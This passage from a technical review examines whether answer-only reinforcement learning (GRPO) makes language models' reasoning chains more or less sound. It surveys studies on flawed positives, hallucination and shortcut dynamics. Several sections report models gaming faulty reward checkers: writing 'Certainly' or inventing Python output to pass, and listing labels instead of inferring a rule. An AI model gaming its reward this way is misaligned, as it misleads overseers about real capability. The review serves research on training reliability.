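Lu and colleagues tested the effect of flawed positives separately by fine-tuning the model on 50,000 responses. With 30% flawed positives in the set instead of none, the model scored 61.3 rather than 63.1 on We-Math and 77.0 rather than 78.6 on MathVista, but slightly higher on HRBench8K, a test of reading high-resolution images. But fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every example, while GRPO also makes flawed chains less likely when they end in a wrong answer.

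The 32-billion-parameter judge flagged 46% of 30,000 flawed positives with no reference, 50% with the right answer and 82% with a full reference solution. The right answer alone barely helped it find errors that hadn't changed the answer, while a full solution helped much more. The 82% figure is probably too high, because Lu and colleagues built the set from responses that the same judge had already rejected.

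### Do reasoning models state more falsehoods?

Li and Ng argue that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models hallucinate more, stating false or invented claims as fact. They compared pairs of models with and without reasoning training on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA and the Chinese HalluQA test whether a model answers truthfully, and HaluEval-QA asks it to pick the correct answer from two options. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for these models and for Li and Ng's own method, FSPO.

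| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| The same base model after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

These large drops are weak evidence about GRPO because the distilled model learned by imitating R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of its own. Its 11.6% on HaluEval-QA is also hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge, since random guessing would score about 50%. Many of its responses probably didn't give a usable answer.

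Li and Ng also read 200 questions from HaluEval-QA that V3 answered correctly and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the failures to incorrect reasoning steps. Because they chose only questions R1 got wrong, this sample can't show whether correct answers also relied on false facts.

Their theory has three parts:

- When right answers are rare, the training signal is noisy. If a response succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the gradient divided by its squared mean is $(1-p)/p$. That is 1 when half the responses succeed and 99 when 1% do.
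- To find rare right answers, the model must keep its outputs varied, which makes it more likely to write something false.
- A model that is certain of a wrong answer gets no signal to change.

All three parts concern questions that the model mostly gets wrong, so they don't explain why training would reinforce a false fact behind a right answer. The second part also assumes that the model keeps exploring, but standard clipping tends to make outputs less varied. The third part does apply to beliefs, as the vitamin K example showed.

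Studies disagree about the overall trend. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Li and Ng's result with research in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it.

### Rewarding true sentences

FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization) adjusts the credit given to individual sentences in a response. A checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages and scores it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the answer reward. It then reverses the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in responses with a positive advantage and for supported sentences in responses with a negative one.

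If a response has an advantage of +1.29, a sentence that contradicts the evidence gets −1.29. This would penalize the claim about platelets even though the answer was right, but only if the passages mentioned how the body makes platelets. Otherwise, the sentence would count as neutral and keep its +1.29.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions with passages attached and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Besides the gains in the table, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. They also ran ordinary GRPO on the same data, and FSPO's chains were more factual than GRPO's at a similar length. This comparison of two rewards during training shows that checking sentences helps, but it doesn't by itself show that GRPO made false statements more common than before training.

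*GLoC-EHR* (2026) applies a related idea to hospital records. It trains a model with GRPO to list the evidence for its answer and gives no credit for findings that the patient's record doesn't support.

### Rewarding refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *KnowRL* that rewarding a model for right answers reached through made-up facts trains it to make up facts. They give this as the reason for their method but don't measure the effect.

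The reward adds three scores. Correct formatting earns +1 and incorrect formatting −1. A right answer earns +2, a refusal to answer +1 and a wrong answer −1. GPT-4o-mini then splits the reasoning chain into single claims and checks them against a knowledge base, and the share of supported claims adds up to 1 more point. With correct formatting, a right answer backed entirely by false claims would earn 3 points, as much as a refusal with a fully supported chain. A right answer in the same group with only true claims would score higher, at 4 points.

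For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, KnowRL cut wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model learned to decline questions it would have got wrong, which is useful, but its share of right answers stayed at about 1.7%, or 5 of the 300 questions.

Ren and colleagues also trained with parts of the reward removed.

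| Reward | Wrong on SimpleQA | Wrong on ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer or refusal | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 58.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the answer and refusal scores. Without them, rewarding true facts in the reasoning chain slightly increased wrong answers. Adding the fact score to the other two improved results by 3 points in English but worsened them by 17 points in Chinese. When Ren and colleagues penalised refusals instead of rewarding them, wrong answers on SimpleQA went back up to 78.7%.

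The accuracy of individual facts in the reasoning chains rose steadily during training. But the reward directly included factual accuracy, so we can't infer from this rise what an answer-only reward would have done.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have followed one specific false belief through answer-only training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes close by applying GRPO to chosen false facts, but it rewards the model for acting as if they were true. We can therefore infer little from it about how answer-only training affects a false belief that merely happens to give right answers.

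*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trains a model on its own majority answers instead of an answer key. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the model was rewarded for wrong majority answers and those answers were reinforced. Hiding the wrong labels kept training stable. With a correct answer key, by contrast, a false belief is rewarded only when it leads to the right answer.

Researchers can already test this directly. *Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on synthetic documents or conversations can implant a false fact in a model. A researcher could implant the belief about platelets, run answer-only GRPO on questions where the belief always leads to the right answer, and ask the model about platelets before and after the GRPO run. A second run could add questions where the belief leads to a wrong answer. If the arithmetic above is right, the added questions should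 weaken the belief only if the model sometimes reasons without it.

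## How the assumption can hold at first and fail later

The Logic Prior compares how often sound and flawed chains reach the correct answer on average. The average for flawed chains can be low even if one flawed method works nearly every time, because most flawed chains use methods that rarely work. GRPO makes the unsuccessful chains less common, so a growing share of the remaining flawed chains are successful. This raises β, which can overtake α partway through training.

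### A shortcut hidden in the average

Suppose a model answers one question in three ways. The shares and success rates below are invented for illustration, and the advantages follow from the theorem's formulas.

| Type of chain | Share of responses | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +1.02 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 95% | +1.12 |
| Other flawed | 60% | 5% | −0.71 |

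The shortcut is an unsound method that happens to suit this question. Over both kinds of flawed chain,

$$\beta = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.05}{0.8} = 0.275$$

which is far below α = 0.90. The Logic Prior holds, and flawed chains have an average advantage of −0.26, as the theorem predicts. But only the other flawed chains pull that average below zero. The shortcut gets more credit than sound reasoning from the very first update.

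Following the example further takes a rule for how the shares change. In the simplest one, the share $p_i$ of each type grows in proportion to its current size and its average advantage $A_i$:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i A_i$$

Biologists use an equation of this form, called the replicator equation, to describe natural selection. Applied to the example, it gives these stages:

| | Start | Early | Sound chains peak | Much later |
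|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 30% | 43% | 20% |
| Shortcut | 20% | 32% | 54% | 80% |
| Other flawed | 60% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| β | 0.275 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of sound chains | +1.02 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 59% | 90% | 94% |

As the other flawed chains disappear, sound chains and the shortcut both become more common, and the share of sound chains more than doubles. Once the shortcut makes up more than 17 in 18 of the flawed chains, β exceeds α and each update reduces the share of sound chains. The decline is slow because the success rates are close, at 90% for sound chains and 95% for the shortcut. The share of sound chains takes about three times as long to fall back to 20% as it took to peak.

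Accuracy rises the whole time, so a developer who tracks only right answers would see nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that $p_c$ keeps rising holds here only for updates up to the peak.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as reinforcing features that are more common in successful responses than in failed ones to the same question, without identifying which action caused the success. At the start of the example, sound chains make up 45% of the successes and 3% of the failures. In the last column, they make up 19% of the successes and 33% of the failures, so sound reasoning is now more common in failed responses.

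Comparing successes with failures usually helps, but it can't remove a shortcut that hardly ever fails. In that paper's experiments, models could merge several elementary steps into one, and some of the merged steps were invalid. Reinforcement learning kept the invalid ones rare, while a method called RFT, which does not weigh successes against failures, accumulated many more of them.

A full reversal also requires some sound chains to go unrewarded. If α is 1, as it nearly is under Wen and colleagues' definition of a correct chain, a shortcut can earn reward as often as sound reasoning but not more often. Length limits, badly formatted answers and errors in the answer key could all lower α to 0.90.

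Researchers can also create a reversal on purpose. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained a model with GRPO, first in an environment without loopholes and then in others that contained hints or a biased reward. The second stage continued until the model earned more reward than it had in the first. By then it had learned to exploit the loophole and had lost its ability to reason. This stopping rule guaranteed that the loophole would earn more reward than honest reasoning, so the experiment shows what can happen in that case but not how often it arises.

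### What a constant J leaves out

The reversal seems to contradict *Rate or Fate?*, in which Rad and colleagues conclude that an unreliable checker changes the speed of training but not where it ends up. Their result depends on Youden's J, which is α − β when we treat the answer check as a noisy test of the chain. The earlier equation for $p_c$ covers one good method and one bad one. Their equation for several of each has an extra positive factor, which is larger when each class consists of only a few methods. Only J can change the direction of training, so flawed chains die out if J stays positive and take over if it stays negative.

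To derive this, Rad and colleagues assumed that all bad methods have the same success rate, so β can't change when the mix of flawed chains changes. Without that assumption, J can change sign. In the three-type example, it goes from 0.625 to 0 and then to −0.05. They acknowledge that a checker's error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

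A positive J doesn't always eliminate flawed chains either. With GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, the equation has a stable balance point where their share is lower than in the reference model but above zero.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B by randomly flipping a Python checker's verdicts. They trained for 1,410 steps with groups of 8 and averaged five runs for each setting. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy.

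| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs seems to do slightly more harm than rejecting right ones. A flawed positive is an error of the first kind, because a bad chain is accepted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would eventually have caught up with the accurate one.

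Other random-noise experiments fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi report one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

The larger difficulty is that flawed positives aren't random. When Rad and colleagues passed a wrong program by chance, the same program could fail the next time the model wrote it, so no particular mistake was reliably rewarded. A memorized answer or a well-suited shortcut, by contrast, succeeds every time. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the model can produce what triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior, and they note that there is not yet a theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

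### A head start can decide the winner

When two methods earn the same reward, the one that the model already uses more may crowd out the other. Rad and colleagues get this result by giving each method one adjustable number that sets its probability, and training those numbers with ordinary gradient steps. A common method appears in more of the samples, so its number moves further. For two methods $i$ and $j$ that share the same average advantage A, this gives

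$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \eta\,A\,(p_i - p_j)$$

If the answer check is informative, A is positive for methods that reach the right answer. The more common method then extends its lead, and the larger lead causes it to gain further in the next update. Rad and colleagues prove that the order of the methods never changes and that the initial leader ends up with all the probability, unless there is an exact tie.

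This result does not require the leading method to be sound. Suppose a sound method and a shortcut are both always right, and all other responses are wrong and use a single method. The model starts with 15% sound chains, 25% shortcut and 60% wrong answers. Here α is 1 and β is only 0.29, so the Logic Prior holds by a wide margin. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, once wrong answers fall to 1%, the shortcut makes up 87% of responses and sound chains 12%. The share of sound chains rises at first, while wrong answers are disappearing, but ends below its initial 15% even though the sound method is always right.

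The same rule also makes the reversal in the three-type example happen earlier. The share of sound chains now peaks at about 39% instead of 43%, when β is only about 0.76. It starts to fall while sound chains are still clearly more successful than the average flawed chain.

This effect depends heavily on how the model is updated, as Rad and colleagues mention in a footnote. Under the replicator equation used earlier, two equally rewarded methods keep the same ratio, so sound chains and the shortcut would keep their initial 15-to-25 ratio and end up at about 37% and 62%. Neither rule describes a real language model exactly, because its methods share billions of parameters. Sampling also adds randomness, especially in small groups, so a method that starts slightly behind could still win.

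But neither rule helps sound reasoning become more common than a shortcut that reaches the correct answer equally often. If pretraining has made the shortcut more common, the answer-only reward at best leaves their ratio unchanged.

### When every answer is right

Training can also stop before it has removed the flawed chains, because groups whose answers are all right give no signal and become more common as accuracy rises. If the responses are independent, the chance that all of them are right is the accuracy raised to the power of the group size:

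| Accuracy on the question | All right, group of 8 | All right, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 94% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

If sound chains and a shortcut both always reach the correct answer, then α and β are both 1 once the other flawed chains have disappeared. The question then gives no further signal, so more training on it may never remove the shortcut.

Soundness may have improved little by then, as the three-type example shows. Suppose sound chains and the shortcut each succeed 100% of the time, instead of 90% and 95%. Under the replicator equation, accuracy rises from 43% to 100%, but the share of right answers that come from sound reasoning rises only from 47% to 50%.

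Unlike the reversal, this dead end can occur when α is 1. It requires only a flawed method that always gets the question right, such as remembering the answer, so it is probably the more common of the two failures.

Sound chains can also become too rare for GRPO to reinforce. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group of $G$ responses contains no right answers with probability $(1-w)^G$, where $w$ is the probability of a right answer. The same formula applies to sound chains. If a shortcut has reduced them to 1% of responses, 92% of groups of 8 contain none. Even if the shortcut later started to fail, GRPO would have no sound chain to reinforce in most groups.

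The model's answers to a question can change even when that question gives no training signal, because updates on other questions move the shared parameters. Zhou argues that models lose rare solutions this way. Training on easier questions makes the model's outputs less varied, and a rare solution can disappear before GRPO has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. In Zhou's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary GRPO no longer solved some problems that the original model had solved only occasionally. Zhou measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, but a rare sound method could disappear in the same way.

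### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random checker errors with systematic ones. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could add a fault to the checker and still track true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a GRPO variant, using four responses per question. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

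| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
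| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, although OLMo's score fell further when half its right answers were rejected. Systematic false passes did the most damage. Systematic rejections did little harm in these runs because the models learned to avoid the format that caused them.

With the near-miss checker, the models learned to give answers close to the correct one. By about step 50 of training, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response then earned a reward, and learning stalled because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose responses are all marked right.

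The two keywords led to different results because the models answered differently with each one. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, while with "python" they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference using what they call a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had under an accurate checker.

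They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases associated with bad answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", the model repeated the prompt again and again. Rarer phrases associated with bad answers faded, while phrases associated with good answers spread and caused a plateau. The trigger "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that initially never wrote the word.

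We can apply these results to flawed reasoning by treating a sound chain of reasoning as the correct sum and the answer check as the faulty checker. A habit such as testing small cases often appears in sound chains too, so rewarding it might only stall progress. Writing down a remembered answer with no derivation replaces sound reasoning, so if this habit is common from the start, rewarding it could eliminate sound chains.

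Shortcuts are most dangerous when they nearly always work. When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with an accurate checker. This follows from the theorem's algebra, because a method that succeeds half the time becomes more common only while the average reward is below one half, and these models soon learned to do better than that by adding correctly.

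The experiments also suggest that measuring α and β before training isn't enough. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, so its J was higher, but training with it gave worse final results, especially for OLMo. The researchers conclude that neither the initial error rate nor J predicts the outcome.

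Another of their experiments had a more encouraging result. The checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it passed almost nothing. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. A low α may therefore be temporary if the model can find a form of sound reasoning that earns the reward. For instance, if careful chains keep hitting a length limit, the model might learn to shorten them. But models don't always adapt in a useful way. OLMo got past the same checker by adding repetitive words that confused the checker's language detector.

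Egashira and colleagues' checkers rewarded wrong sums, but an answer-only reward with a correct answer key rewards a flawed chain of reasoning only if its final answer is right. The collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't carry over to that kind of reward. Sound chains could still become as rare as correct sums did in the "python" runs, even while accuracy stayed high.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

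Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead studied errors already present in a widely used set of programming tests. Its author preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them before collecting the data. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, with groups of 8 sampled answers per task. In one set of runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task.

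A program that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones counted as a false pass. Like a flawed positive, it earned the same reward as a genuine success. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so any positive advantage went to false passes. On the tasks whose original tests let the most false passes through, only 15% of groups with mixed rewards included a genuine solution.

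Even so, the share of false passes did not grow in any of the three model families. In the Qwen runs, it was 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% at the end. The 800-step runs give stronger evidence for one family than for the other. In the first, the test could detect an increase of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. In the second, it would have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

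The models seem to have kept making mistakes they made before training, without learning to exploit the weak tests. On the tasks where false passes persisted, the untrained models had already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. On the task with the most genuinely wrong passes, all 55 were different programs. This counts against the idea that training concentrated on one exact program, though different programs can still contain the same mistake.

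The replicator equation predicts this steady share for equally rewarded methods. By analogy, an answer-only reward might leave the share of flawed reasoning among right answers roughly what it was after pretraining. That would be a milder failure than the reversal in the three-type example, but training still wouldn't reduce that share as accuracy improves.

The analogy has limits. Only about half of the false passes in the Qwen runs were wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the generated tests were faulty. The tasks were also short and the models small. Better tests can expose a wrong program, but checking the final answer can't expose flawed reasoning that gets it right. Weak tests barely reduced performance on new tasks, where the two sets of runs differed by only 0.2 percentage points, but that comparison scored programs, not reasoning.

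Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on logic puzzles that comes closer to flawed reasoning with a right answer. The model had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether it had labelled the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one did so on as many as 74% of the hard tasks. The checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 out of 10. Gupta and Joshi classify the result as a plateau, in which true performance stops improving while the measured reward keeps rising.

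## What happens to chain quality in training runs

Researchers who have judged reasoning chains during training that rewards only final answers report conflicting results. In one large run, a growing share of the right answers came from sound chains. In another, the share hardly changed, and in one maze experiment it fell by almost half. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured and in how easily flawed reasoning could produce the right answer.

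### A growing share of sound chains

The main evidence for improvement comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B. Other researchers had trained DAPO-Qwen-32B from that base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using the GRPO variant DAPO. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts, K, increased. Under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a chain judge to pass the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at K = 1,024. Many of the base model's extra right answers must therefore have come from reasoning that the judge rejected.

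The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which was published after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain it. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already find sound solutions given enough attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems with free-form answers.

Skywork-OR1-Math-7B also showed no clear gap from the distilled model it was compared with, at least for large K. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught that model most of the reasoning that answer-only training could.

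To see when the improvement happened, the researchers repeated the DAPO training, which took 32 GPUs more than two weeks. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, short of the 50% DAPO's developers had reported. P(CC|CA), the share of right answers whose reasoning chains the judge accepts, began to rise early and kept rising on average through 400 steps. This happened both on questions the base model could sometimes answer and on questions it had failed in all 64 attempts. Accuracy also rose, so responses with both sound reasoning and right answers became more common overall, as the theorem predicts.

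The improvement was incomplete, however. By step 400, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but the median P(CC|CA) on those questions was only about 0.7. Groups with only right answers give no training signal, so further training on the same questions could do little to fix the remaining flawed chains.

These figures depend on a judge with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may simply have learned to write chains in which this judge finds no errors. But training never used the judge's verdicts, so it did not directly reward chains for fooling the judge.

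The judge could also have made the final figure too low. In Mang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected 17% of sound solutions and passed 3% of flawed ones. If the judge had the same error rates, a measured 70% would mean that about 84% of the right answers had sound reasoning.

### A flawed share that stays near 30%

Ding and colleagues instead measured the share of right answers with flawed reasoning. They first tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on questions from the DAPO collection, before any further training. Qwen3-32B, which they used to judge the reasoning, found flaws in the reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the right answers. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO questions with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% throughout.

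A constant share might suggest that reasoning didn't improve, but sound chains can still become much more common. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while 30% of the right answers remain flawed:

| Share of all responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound chain | 28% | 56% |
| Right answer, flawed chain | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 20% |

Sound chains and flawed positives both double, while wrong answers become less common. Flawed reasoning therefore still accounts for 30% of correct answers, so someone who trusts the reasoning because the answer is correct will be misled as often as before.

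In the example, β, the success rate of flawed chains, also rises with training. If every wrong answer comes from a flawed chain, α is 1. Before training, 12 of 72 flawed chains reach the right answer, so β is 0.17. After training, 24 of 44 do, so β is 0.55. The gap between α and β therefore shrinks from 0.83 to 0.45, although Wen and colleagues expect it to widen during training.

Their own run also seems to contradict that expectation. If the model always answers a question correctly but some of its chains are flawed, β is 1 on that question. Their median of 0.7 suggests that many of the training questions came close to this, unless most of the rejected chains were actually sound.

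### How both results can be true

The two runs drew questions from the same collection but used different models and judges, and possibly different averaging methods. Wen and colleagues calculated P(CC|CA) for each question and then averaged over questions, so each question counted equally. Ding and colleagues report a share of correct responses, which suggests that they pooled correct responses from all questions. Pooling gives more weight to questions the model answers correctly more often.

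Ding and colleagues grouped questions by how often a model got them right. They found that flawed positives, which are right answers reached through flawed reasoning, made up a much larger share of the right answers on questions the model usually failed. As training progresses, the model gets more of these hard questions right, which can raise the share of flawed positives among all right answers even while reasoning improves on every question.

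In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flawed share before | Flawed share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 70% | 100% | 25% | 15% |
| Hard half | 10% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| All right answers pooled | 40% | 80% | 30% | 30% |

The flawed share falls by 10 percentage points in each half, but the pooled flawed share stays at 30%, so pooling would show no improvement over the training run. Averaging over questions would show an improvement, with the sound share rising from 55% to 65%.

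This doesn't prove that averaging explains the difference between the two runs. To find out, researchers would have to calculate both figures for the same run.

Ding and colleagues group questions by accuracy, which they treat as a proxy for how far the model has learned each one. They conclude that flawed positives are stepping stones that become rarer as learning progresses. But the grouping compares different questions at one time and doesn't follow any question through training, and flawed positives showed no overall decline in their training run.

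### When the right answer is hard to guess

Answer-only reward should improve reasoning more clearly when flawed chains rarely reach the right answer. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities that link them, and the model must find the probability distribution of one variable. The answer must be correct to within about 0.01, so a guess rarely succeeds.

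One study trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters with GRPO, using a reward mostly for the answer and partly for its format. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked 80 chains for each type of question, from before and after training, for errors in deriving the solution, such as treating two dependent variables as independent. After training, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models made far fewer of these errors. o4-mini's judgments aren't very precise, since they matched those of the paper's first author on only 25 of 30 chains.

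Unlike P(CC|CA), this measurement included chains with wrong answers. Chains with derivation errors were much more likely to end in a wrong answer, which is direct evidence for the Logic Prior on this task.

Before training, the smallest model attempted the calculation but rarely got it right. After training, unlike the larger models, it often gave an answer without calculating anything. Lu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because its calculations had so often failed. None of the models learned the standard method for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if one variable had been different. The researchers found no attempts at that method before or after training, so GRPO had no examples of it to reinforce.

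*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a more modest improvement on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Language-model judges found fewer errors in individual steps after answer-only training, particularly on problems where training had corrected the final answer. The paper calls this improved coherence and cautions that locally consistent steps don't prove that the whole solution is valid.

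### Mazes with a trace that a program can check

All these results rely on language models as judges. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by using a task where a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model writes a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The trace records each cell the search adds to its list and each cell it finishes with. A program replays these operations and rejects the trace if any operation breaks the rules or if the final path differs from the one the search found.

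The researchers trained one model on mazes without loops and another on mazes that can contain loops because their walls are placed randomly. They then trained each model with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the same type it had seen before.

On mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct paths that had a valid trace was 97.1% before GRPO and 98.2% after. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose much more, but valid traces became less common. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

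| Checkpoint | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct path, valid trace | Correct path, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% | 10.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 28.6% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% | 50.4% |

The share of responses with both a correct path and a valid trace rose at first and then fell below its starting level, while accuracy kept improving. The three-type example, in which the average hid a shortcut, followed the same pattern.

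This case complicates the claim that $p_c$ rises monotonically. Under the checker's rules, a valid trace must lead to a correct path, so α is 1. From the table, β was about 20% at the start, 62% at checkpoint 70 and 82% at checkpoint 140. The Logic Prior therefore held on average throughout, yet valid traces became less common in the second half of training. This shows that α > β on average is not enough to keep the share of sound chains rising during a real run. It doesn't contradict the theorem's proof, because the theorem covers one update on one question and these figures are averages over new mazes.

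The difference between the two kinds of maze fits the theorem better. In mazes without loops, only one direct route leads to the goal, and β stayed low, at 10% before GRPO and 13% after. Mazes with loops can have many correct paths, and the checker didn't require the shortest one, so a faulty search has more ways to succeed.

A single wrong operation among hundreds makes a trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still be mostly correct. If errors are independent, 81% of 500-operation traces would be valid at one error per 2,400 operations, and 43% at one per 600. The model may have become slightly less accurate at each operation without learning any particular shortcut.

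Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found similarly mixed effects in chess, where a program can also check each move. They trained models on human games, then used GRPO to train them on puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. On hard puzzles, GRPO training led the models to often choose some correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also made some incorrect moves more likely. An incorrect move earns no reward on its own puzzle, so this increase probably came from training on other puzzles.

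### Learning from chains that a judge rejected

To assess chains without relying entirely on a judge, Wen and colleagues also tested how much a model could learn from them. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains from the base model, steps 0 to 20 of their training run, steps 180 to 200, and the finished DAPO model, then compared the copies on AIME 2024 and 2025. All the chains answered the same training questions.

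Fine-tuning on chains from later in the training run produced better models. Chains from the finished DAPO model were enough to train a model that almost matched its accuracy on single attempts, without any reinforcement learning. The researchers also fine-tuned separately on chains the judge had passed and chains it had rejected. Even the rejected chains generally became more useful for fine-tuning as the run went on. The researchers take this as a sign that the overall quality of these chains had improved despite their errors.

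There are several possible reasons. The late rejected chains may have contained only harmless slips, or the judge may have been wrong to reject them. They may also have contained real errors along with useful habits, such as checking intermediate results.

But the test measures whether chains help a model reach right answers, which doesn't require the chains to be valid. Valmeekam and colleagues showed this by pairing each training maze with a trace from a different maze. Among models trained and tested on mazes without loops, the one trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on mismatched traces solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it produced was valid. GRPO then raised that last model's accuracy to 99.5%, and none of the traces accompanying its correct paths was valid.

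A small model that writes only maze tokens is very different from Qwen2.5-32B, but the researchers report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on the same task. The fine-tuning test therefore supports the claim that training made chains more useful, though it is weak evidence that they became more sound.

### Does the answer depend on the chain?

Yu and colleagues defined one measure of whether the model uses its chain to reach the answer and another of whether a reader could follow the chain.

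Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model uses the chain. The researchers cut off a chain of $T$ tokens after token $k$, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives its original answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full chain, and average over all the cuts:

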